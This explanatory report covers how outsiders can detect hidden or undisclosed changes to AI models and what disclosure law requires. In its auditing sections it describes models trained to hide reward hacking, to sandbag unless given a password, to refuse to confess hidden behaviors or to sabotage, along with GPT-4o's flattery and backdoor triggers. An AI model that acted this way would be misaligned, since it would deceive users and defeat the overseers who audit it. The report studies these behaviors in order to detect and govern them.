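OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25, 2025. Within days, users were posting examples of it praising terrible ideas and encouraging harmful decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and published two explanations over the next few days. Among other changes, the company had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the ratings had weakened the training that normally limited flattery.

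The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, but the company had no test specifically for flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

This was very different from Fable 5, where Anthropic deliberately weakened the model's answers and chose to hide it. OpenAI was trying to improve its model, accidentally made it flatter users, and reversed the change once it discovered the problem. But it had chosen not to announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. For the first few days, OpenAI did not tell users what had changed, and those who noticed the new behavior could not tell whether the company had intended it.

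## How an outsider can detect an undisclosed change to a model

XCP hid its files from Windows' listings but left them on the disk, so Russinovich could detect it by comparing the two. Once he had found the driver, he could read its instructions. With a model, an outsider has no such pair of lists to compare, and the answer to any request depends on billions of numbers that mean very little individually. The outsider mostly has to send requests, collect the answers, and work out whether they differ from what they should be.

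### Signed weights

The easiest check on a downloadable model is whether the file is the one the publisher released. Google (2025) warns that someone could tamper with a model at several points between training and download, for example by adding a behavior that only certain inputs trigger. Signing protects against this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard in which the publisher lists the hash of every file in a release, including the weights and configuration files, and signs the list. NVIDIA signs the models in its online catalog this way.

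Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a log that records each signing, so that a rogue insider can't secretly release a model in the company's name. The log would also help outsiders detect a change made by the company itself, because replacing a published file with an altered one and signing it in the same way would create a second entry.

None of this shows what the file does. Google (2023) wrote that a signature "cannot answer every question" about a model, and proposed adding a signed record of how the publisher built the file and from what. A file can also be exactly what its publisher uploaded and still be useless. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a study of non-working compressed models in public registries, separates the question of whether anyone can reproduce a file from whether it works. CrowdStrike could not have learned about the insecure code DeepSeek-R1 wrote by checking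 that the file's hash matched.

### Comparing a service with a reference

The user of a hosted model can see only its answers. Their wording is usually partly random, so two different answers to the same question don't show that the model has changed. To detect a change, the user has to compare many answers.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a change as a standard statistical problem. The null hypothesis is that the service and a trusted reference copy of the model produce each possible answer with the same probability. The auditor sends the same prompts to both and calculates a test statistic, which measures how much the two sets of answers differ. If the statistic is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

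Their statistic is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same character or word fragment. Then:

MMD = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two service answers) − 2 × (average similarity of one answer from each)

Suppose the prompt asks for heads or tails. The reference returns "heads" 70 percent of the time and the service returns it 50 percent of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two service answers match with probability 0.5, as do a reference answer and a service answer. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. If the service also returned "heads" 70 percent of the time, the MMD would be 0.58 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.

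With a limited number of answers, the result is rarely exactly zero, even if the models are identical. To see how large it gets by chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle all the answers together, split them into two new groups, and recalculate. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a result at least as large as the original, the difference is probably not due to chance.

The test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent in trials with known changes, using 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each. The changes included quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training was on computer code and the test prompts were excerpts from Wikipedia. To detect a change, an auditor may therefore not need to guess what it was about.

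In the summer of 2024, Gao and her colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. Eleven of them, or 35 percent, differed from the weights Meta had published. Some were as far from the original as an entirely different model would have been. Each audit cost less than $1. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that no host saw the results before publication.)

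These auditors could use Meta's published weights as an independent reference. With a closed model such as Claude, an outsider can usually compare the developer's service only with its own earlier answers, which someone must have collected before the change.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, made it cheap enough to check for changes all the time. Checking a service every hour would cost about 52 cents a year. They set the randomness to its minimum, so the model nearly always gives its most probable next word. For a few prompts, two words are practically tied, and the service sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and then one of the words stops appearing. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice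 from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. Two others might have had a similar cause, and the rest remain unexplained.

### Innocent differences

The same model can behave differently on different hosts for ordinary technical reasons. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared hosts of a single open model by asking for random numbers and strings, and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart. The causes were quantization and low-level software differences, so a test that treated every difference as cheating would wrongly accuse nearly every host.

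*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore widens the null hypothesis to cover a range of legitimate settings. Such settings tend to shift all of a service's answers together, so the method adjusts for the overall shift and then counts individual answers that the advertised model would still be very unlikely to give. On 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9 percent of the time. When 10 percent of 200 requests went to a different model, it detected the change at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of the 16 setups tested. Two earlier tests, one adapted from Gao and her colleagues' method, never detected the change under comparable conditions.

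But API-TAIL failed completely in one of the 16 settings, even with 400 requests. The substitute there was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform. Of all the settings, this one is the closest to a developer quietly sending some of its customers to an older model.

A statistical test also can't identify the cause of a difference. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) could usually detect a complete model swap with 250 requests, for less than five cents, but they note that their test alone can't distinguish a different model from a hidden prompt, an added tool or some other change to the service. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 24 unofficial reseller services for well-known models and found that 11 failed an identity test. They treated a match with another model as support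 for substitution but not as proof, and drew no conclusion about the operators' intent.

Knowing that something changed on a particular day may give a customer reason to ask questions, but not enough evidence to accuse a developer of concealment.

### One request in 3,000

All these tests work best when a change affects most answers. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's hidden safeguard would affect 0.03 percent of traffic.

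If a behavior affects a fraction p of requests, the chance that n random requests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of meeting it at least once, an auditor needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of requests affected | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.03 percent | 9,985 |

An audit with 250 random requests would have had about a 7 percent chance of including even one that Fable 5 weakened.

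Meeting the behavior is also not the same as recognizing it. Zhang, Zhang and Qin worked out the cost for a service that sends a fraction ε of its requests to a substitute model, and the same arithmetic applies here. Suppose a fraction q of the affected answers have some telltale sign. The number of requests needed to see the sign at least once, with a chance δ of missing it, is

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

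With ε = 0.0003, δ = 0.05, and a sign in one out of ten affected answers, this comes to about 100,000 requests. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5 percent over that many requests, the sign must also appear in no more than about one in 2 million answers from an unaltered model.

A weakened answer may have no such sign, since good models sometimes give mediocre answers. The auditor then has to detect a slight shift in the overall pattern of answers, and the number of queries needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For Fable 5, 1/ε is about 3,300 and 1/ε² is about 11 million, before multiplying by other factors, so no customer is going to run that test.

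Auditors can, however, choose requests by subject instead of at random. Anthropic's system card named the subjects that would trigger the safeguard. Without the card, a tester would have had to guess them. If half of a tester's questions about training systems had triggered the safeguard, five questions would have given a 97 percent chance of triggering it at least once. The tester would still have needed good answers to compare with the weakened ones.

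### Looking for planted behavior

Researchers can test an auditing method by planting a behavior in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. In one such test in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded answers, and to conceal that objective. Four teams with different levels of access investigated the model, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

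Human teams are expensive, and a team can't repeat a test once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead had an AI agent investigate 56 altered versions of a Llama model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and the researchers had trained it not to confess. The agent made ten guesses after each investigation, and one correct guess counted as success. This standard is generous, since a regulator would soon stop taking an auditor seriously if nine of its ten accusations were wrong.

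The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with an ordinary chat interface. It succeeded in 58 percent with the best tool, which had another AI model write many varied openings of plain text for the target model to continue. Tools that examined the target's internal numbers did less well, although they helped with some models. Success also depended heavily on how the target had been trained. Across all tools, the agent's average success rate was 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it. The average fell to 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which had learned from sample conversations and then received tougher training against confessing.

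One of the altered models gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, since it had no reason to say it worked at Anthropic. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model produced users who said they worked there. With this clue, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. This method avoids the sampling problem because the model produces the rare trigger itself. The method probably would not have worked on Fable 5, where separate classifiers decided which requests to weaken, so the model may not have learned anything about the trigger.

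In the test most like Fable 5's case, the auditors classified only one of five models correctly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes this exercise, led by the UK AI Security Institute, in detecting models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared the five models. Two did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the underperformers, but it missed one and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. The underperformers were especially hard to detect from their answers because they had learned to imitate a real, weaker model.

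The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the underperformers' full ability, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Five models are too few to give a reliable error rate. The first team was trying hard to fool the auditors, but a developer that wanted to hide a weakened model could try just as hard. Users of a hosted service also usually can't retrain the model as these auditors did.

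Auditors do better when a model isn't hiding anything. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated tester found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report on three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, but not to conceal the sabotage. A person working with an AI agent identified all three and didn't accuse either of two harmless models.

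### Subtracting one version from another

If a developer publishes two versions of a model, an auditor can subtract the old weights from the new ones. For each table of weights W, the difference is

ΔW = W(new) − W(old)

The difference between the original and changed weights is still a huge table of numbers, but it may have a simple structure. For example, one fine-tuning method adds BA to the original weights W, where B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. Subtracting W from the changed weights then gives exactly BA. Although this table contains 16.8 million numbers, it can push the model's internal state in only 8 independent directions, few enough for a person to examine. Training that changes all the weights freely leaves a difference with a less simple structure.

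*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes an existing method, Watch the Weights, that finds the strongest of these directions and flags prompts that activate them unusually strongly compared with harmless prompts. An AI model then tries to work out what each direction represents from the prompts that activate it most. Another method runs both versions of the model on ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning and compares their internal numbers over the first few words.

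*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to each possible next word. These probabilities can reveal a change too slight to alter the answer. The method detected hidden objectives in some difficult cases where an earlier method had failed.

The methods are hard to rank because their published scores are not comparable. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that researchers have scored some on catching individual prompts and others on describing the whole model. The tools can also produce false differences. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a pattern that seemed to distinguish two models also appeared in an artificial test where the true differences were known. It vanished from the test when the analysis used a larger set of features and had fewer true ones to recover, so the tool itself probably produced part of the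 pattern.

Subtracting an earlier version's weights can reveal a hidden behavior only if that version lacks it, and Fable 5 had its safeguard from the first release. Subtracting Mythos 5's weights instead would have given zero everywhere, because the two models have the same weights.

### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What an outsider can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
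| The service only | Its answers differ from a reference or from last month's | The cause, and whether there are rare behaviors nobody triggered |
| The weights | The file is the publisher's, and the model behaves a certain way in repeatable tests | Whether other triggers exist, and what the developer's own service adds |
| The weights of two versions | Training changed the model, and sometimes on what subject | Whether the developer intended every effect |
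| The training data | What the developer set out to teach | Side effects that no single example would reveal |

Training data is the best evidence of intent in this table. Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behavior using 6,000 sample conversations, half of which demonstrated it. Anyone who read a few dozen would probably have noticed the behavior. Reading the data would have helped much less with GPT-4o's flattery, which came partly from a very large number of users clicking thumbs-up.

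Even an auditor with all four kinds of access could have missed Fable 5's safeguard, because it was in the software around the model. The auditor would also have needed to see the classifiers and what they switched on.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds that a dishonest service could recognize well-known test questions and use the genuine model only for those. It suggests trusted execution environments, protected hardware that can prove to a customer which model it is running. This would give users of a hosted model something like the hash they now lack, with the same limitation. The developer or host would also have to agree to install the hardware.

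## What disclosure is owed when a model is modified

The Sony BMG and Lenovo cases support a short argument about AI models:

1. Knowing that a product comes from its official source tells users who published it. It does not mean that they have consented to everything it does.
2. A vendor wrongs its users if it conceals a function that would matter to their choices, or one that causes them substantial harm they cannot reasonably avoid.
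3. Some modifications to AI models add functions of this kind.
4. Developers must therefore disclose those modifications.

Regulators showed Sony BMG and Lenovo no leniency for being official sources. Users who accept terms that let an AI developer change its service at any time still don't know what has changed, though the developer might argue that they consented. XCP's users were in the same position when they clicked "accept" on a license that didn't mention the hidden driver.

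The second premise combines the FTC's tests for deception and unfairness but does not weigh benefits against harm. Disclosure is not enough for some functions, because people who are told about a danger cannot always avoid it. The order against Sony BMG banned cloaking even if the company disclosed it, and there may be changes to models that a developer should not make even with disclosure.

The third premise is easier to dispute, because models differ from CDs and laptops. People had been playing CDs for over twenty years and knew what to expect, whereas chatbots are new and their developers change them often. XCP and VisualDiscovery also ran on customers' own computers, while a hosted model runs on the developer's. California accused Sony BMG of unauthorized access to computers, and Lenovo's customers made similar claims, but a developer that alters a model on its own server is not accessing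 anyone else's computer. Its users would mostly have to rely on laws against misleading or injuring consumers.

### What users expect from a model

In July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy that would answer this question. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns companies against steering their systems' answers away from what consumers reasonably expect. The FTC reasons that AI companies advertise their products as trying to give the best possible answer, and that consumers believe this. A company that secretly designs its model to pursue some other goal may therefore be deceiving consumers.

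Stanford Law School's *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026) explains that the analysis would be the same whether the company wanted to make money, influence public opinion or obey a state law. The company could avoid liability by disclosing that goal clearly and conspicuously. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, and a single notice that later appeared only in the fine print probably wouldn't be either, according to PPC Land (2026). Inside Privacy (2026) notes that the FTC treats hallucinations, the false statements that models make because of their technical limits, as a separate matter.

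This is close to the argument from Sony BMG and Lenovo, but it assumes a lot about what users expect. In a joint comment, State Attorneys General (2026) urged the FTC not to adopt the policy because it rests on the "flawed premise" that AI models' answers are inherently neutral and reliable. Developers train every chatbot toward someone's idea of a good answer, so no neutral version exists for comparison. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) similarly argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build these systems.

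In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), Bilal Sayyed of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argues that the FTC did not follow its own rules on deception. He objects that the agency inferred one promise for the whole industry from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which few people would take literally. The FTC also cited a figure that over 90 percent of users do not check AI answers. This may show that people rely on the answers, but it does not show what they believe about how developers trained the model.

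Sayyed would limit the policy to what someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. The narrower policy would still cover many undisclosed modifications. For example, whether a developer secretly gave some customers a weaker model is a question of fact that can be answered without defining "accuracy".

The FTC's proposal is also selective. Its examples include models that developers steer toward "equity", but a footnote exempts refusals to produce legally unprotected content and limits imposed for cybersecurity. Sayyed points out that an undisclosed safety limit also steers users away from what they asked for. The argument from the Sony BMG and Lenovo cases does not support this exemption, because a good reason for restricting a model does not by itself justify concealing the restriction. Sony BMG was entitled to limit copying,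 but the FTC still objected to how it hid the software that did so.

EFF (2026) objected on free speech grounds that the policy would make the FTC the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. A duty to report plain facts, for example that a developer replaced a model on May 3, would be easier to defend. Sayyed notes that the government has more room to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information.

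Even a final policy statement would only describe how the FTC intends to apply existing law. The AI cases Sayyed lists concerned exaggerated claims, such as DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot could replace a lawyer. They would not guide a court in a case against a developer that changed a working model without telling anyone.

### Objections to a duty to disclose

Developers cannot disclose everything a model does, because they do not know everything it does. OpenAI did not expect its April 2025 update to make GPT-4o flatter people, and DeepSeek may not have known that its model wrote worse code for certain groups. A duty to disclose can reasonably cover only what the developer built in deliberately and what it knows or later finds out. That duty alone would reward developers for not looking for problems. In its third charge against Lenovo, the FTC addressed this by treating the failure to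 take reasonable steps to check as a separate wrong. A similar rule could require an AI developer to test its changes, report what it tested for, and tell users if it later discovered a problem.

If developers announced every small adjustment, customers would soon stop reading the announcements. The FTC gave this reason in 2007 for rejecting a broader disclosure about file formats on Sony BMG's packaging, since listing formats that didn't matter to buyers would have diluted the information that did. Ohlhausen wrote in the Lenovo case that "copious disclosures would be both impractical and unhelpful". This is a good objection to disclosing everything, but the argument for disclosure concerns only changes that matter to users or harm them. A developer could keep a full public log for specialists and alert ordinary users only to changes likely to affect whether or how they use the model. Anthropic's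 passage on page 13 of the Fable 5 system card served only the specialists.

Vendors that conceal changes might also lose customers to competitors, even without a new duty to disclose. Under its 1983 policy, the FTC looks more closely before bringing a case about a cheap product that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who deceives them will lose their business. Sayyed thinks many AI services fit this description, since people use them constantly and compare them side by side. Competition works best as a check when a change affects most answers, and works badly when the change is as rare as Fable 5's hidden safeguard, which most customers would never encounter.

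People who download free weights have not bought anything, which weakens some legal claims. Lenovo's customers could sue partly because they said they had overpaid for their laptops, and users of a free model could not say that. But the FTC's test for deception also covers claims that affect how people use a product, and companies often publish free models to attract customers to their paid services. A hobbyist who posts a modified model with no commercial purpose may be beyond the FTC's reach, because Section 5 applies to commerce. The moral argument for disclosure still applies to the hobbyist, since a concealed flaw can do as much damage in a free model as in an expensive one.

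Finally, the FTC's settlements with Sony BMG and Lenovo do not bind any court. The second premise has some firmer support, including the FTC's decision in the tractor case and Judge Whyte's ruling that a manufacturer can have a duty to reveal an important fact that its customers don't know. But Whyte was deciding only whether the customers' suit could continue. The FTC can also set aside its own orders, as it did in December 2025 with its 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company, according to PPC Land. The two settlements are good evidence of what regulators of both parties have considered wrong, but weaker evidence of what a court would do.

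### Disclosing a safeguard without explaining how it works

Disclosing a safeguard could help people evade it. How much depends on whether the developer tells users that the safeguard exists, tells them when it has affected a particular answer, or explains how it works.

Users rarely need to know how a modification works. The FTC made Sony BMG disclose the three-copy limit on the package but did not make it publish the code that enforced it. A customer choosing a model to help design computer chips needs to know that it gives weakened answers about chips, but not which phrases the classifier looks for.

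Learning that a safeguard exists also gives an attacker little help, because anyone who asks a chatbot how to make a biological weapon already expects safeguards. A developer that has to withhold some details can say so. California and New York let developers of the most advanced models remove information from their required reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

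Notices on individual answers are riskier, because attackers can use them to probe the safeguard. But attackers can learn the same thing from a refusal, and developers have openly refused dangerous requests for years. To reveal less, the developer has to give a deliberately poor answer that looks normal, which also misleads honest users. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 requests, of which 900 come from legitimate researchers. Hiding the safeguard might slow the people behind the other 100, but it would also give researchers 900 answers they should not trust.

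If a developer could not safely put a notice on each answer, it could still display a permanent warning, for example that answers about training AI models may be weaker than usual. An attacker could not use this warning to tell whether a particular attempt had succeeded. Researchers would know to check the model's answers or use another model.

### Six releases

The table applies the FTC's two tests to six invented releases.

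| Release | Deceptive? | Unfair? | What would cure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A labeled fine-tune | No | No | The label is enough |
| Unannounced compression that lowers accuracy | Yes, if the loss matters and the developer keeps advertising the old scores | Usually not | A new version name and new scores |
| A silent restriction on a subject | Often | Sometimes | A warning where customers choose the model, and a notice on each affected answer |
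| Hidden promotion of a sponsor | Yes | Possibly | A label on each sponsored recommendation |
| Undisclosed data transmission by the accompanying software | Usually | Yes, if the data is sensitive | Notice and consent before it sends anything, separate from the license |
| A harmful behavior triggered by a secret phrase | Yes | Yes | No notice; the developer has to remove it |

Suppose a company fine-tunes a downloadable model on court decisions, gives it a new name, and states on its label which model it started from and what it changed. Users get what the label describes. But the label would be a half-truth if it said the model was as safe as the original when the company's own tests showed that the training had weakened its safeguards.

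Compression is harder to judge because the size of the loss matters. Suppose a hosted model answers 90% of test questions correctly, and its developer then stores the weights less precisely to save money. If the model's score falls to 80%, it makes twice as many mistakes, and the 90% on the developer's website is no longer true. A drop to 89.5% would probably not affect anyone's decision. If the developer had never published a score or otherwise described the model's accuracy, Ohlhausen would probably have called its silence a pure omission, since the model still works. Unfairness would also be difficult to prove, because most customers would lose little and the savings might lower the price, though it would be easier if customers relied on the model for something like checking drug doses.

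Whether a silent restriction is deceptive depends on what the developer has told customers. If it advertises a model for biology research while secretly weakening answers about viruses, it has told a half-truth. If it advertises only a general assistant, the FTC would have to show that users reasonably expected the model's best answers on that subject. To prove unfairness, the FTC would need evidence of substantial injury, such as money wasted on failed experiments. The developer could cite the restriction's public benefit, but a disclosed restriction would provide much of the same benefit. A restriction made for cybersecurity might fall under the exemption in the FTC's proposed policy.

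The hidden sponsor is the easiest case. A user asks which laptop to buy, and the model recommends a brand because its manufacturer paid the developer. Advertisers have to disclose paid endorsements, and most shoppers would want to know about this one. The FTC could charge deception without proving that anyone had lost money. The practice may also be unfair, since a million users who each overspent by $20 would together lose $20 million. A general statement that answers "may include partner content" would not be enough, because users would not know which recommendations to discount.

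Any data transmission comes from the software that runs the model, since the weights are only numbers, so checking the hash of the weights would not reveal it. If a company advertises a model that "runs entirely on your computer" but supplies an app that uploads every question, the advertisement is false. If people ask the model about their health or legal problems, the uploads could also cause a substantial injury that they had no chance to avoid. Reports that help the company find faults in the app are easier to defend, and the Lenovo order did not always require consent for them.

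A coding model might write secure programs until a prompt contains a secret phrase, and then add a flaw that lets an attacker in. By offering the model as a coding tool, the developer implies that it has no serious hazards of this kind. Users cannot see the danger and get nothing in return for it. Publishing the phrase would let anyone plant it in a document that the model might read. Disclosing only that the phrase exists would leave users with no protection except to stop using the model. For a harmless trigger, such as a phrase that only makes the model report its version number, a line in the documentation would be enough.

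### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It covers developers that have trained, or intend to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The law, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish a report before or when they release a new model of this size or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Making a model available to others for free counts as a release.

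The report must include the model's intended uses, the languages it supports, and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about such risks.

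SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", so each developer decides for itself whether a change is big enough to require a new report. Large developers must publish a description of how they decide, which lets outsiders criticize their standards. It is also unclear whether a new system prompt, or a classifier that diverts some requests to another model, creates a new version of the model.

A report required by law may still reveal little about concealed functionality. "Restrictions on use" could mean only the rules that customers must follow, not limits on how well the model answers. A developer can also comply by putting the required information in a longer document, such as a system card, so a restriction disclosed on page 13 would satisfy the law. A developer could meet every requirement for the report even if its model promoted a sponsor's products.

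Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. They must do so again before releasing a substantial modification, according to CalMatters' summary of existing law. The documentation could help someone trace a behavior to the training examples that produced it. It would be less useful when a developer compresses a model or rewrites its system prompt, because neither change needs new training data.

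New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force in late 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor signed amendments in March to bring the act closer to California's SB 53, effective January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same size threshold as SB 53, has nearly the same rules for reports on new and substantially modified models, and also leaves "substantially modified" undefined. However, the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act and might be able to define the term.

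New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Users cannot sue under the act. Both states' laws leave out companies that merely host another developer's model or fine-tune it with little computing power, so a host that compressed someone else's model would not have to file a report under either law.

### The European Union

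Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical records up to date and give them to regulators on request. Developers must also tell businesses that build products on the model about its abilities and limits, and publish a summary of its training data. Someone who uses a chatbot will normally see only that summary. Developers that publish their weights under a free and open-source license don't have to keep the technical records or inform those businesses, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk.

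The European Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 on how these duties apply when a model changes. If the original developer keeps working on the model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the developer must keep its documentation current. A company that modifies someone else's model generally has to document its changes only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the act.

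Cursor would probably have passed that threshold with Composer 2, since it said its own training accounted for most of the computing power used to make the model. If it offered the model in the EU, it would have owed documentation about its changes. But these duties would not necessarily have led it to tell ordinary users that it had started from Kimi K2.5.

A small modification can be much more dangerous and still fall below the threshold. Sheshadri and colleagues used 6,000 conversations to plant a hidden behavior in a model. Suppose a company did the same to another developer's model, using conversations of 1,000 words each, and the original model was trained on 15 trillion words. For a given model, the computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so fine-tuning on these 6 million words would use about 0.00004 percent of the original amount. That is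 hundreds of thousands of times below the Commission's threshold.
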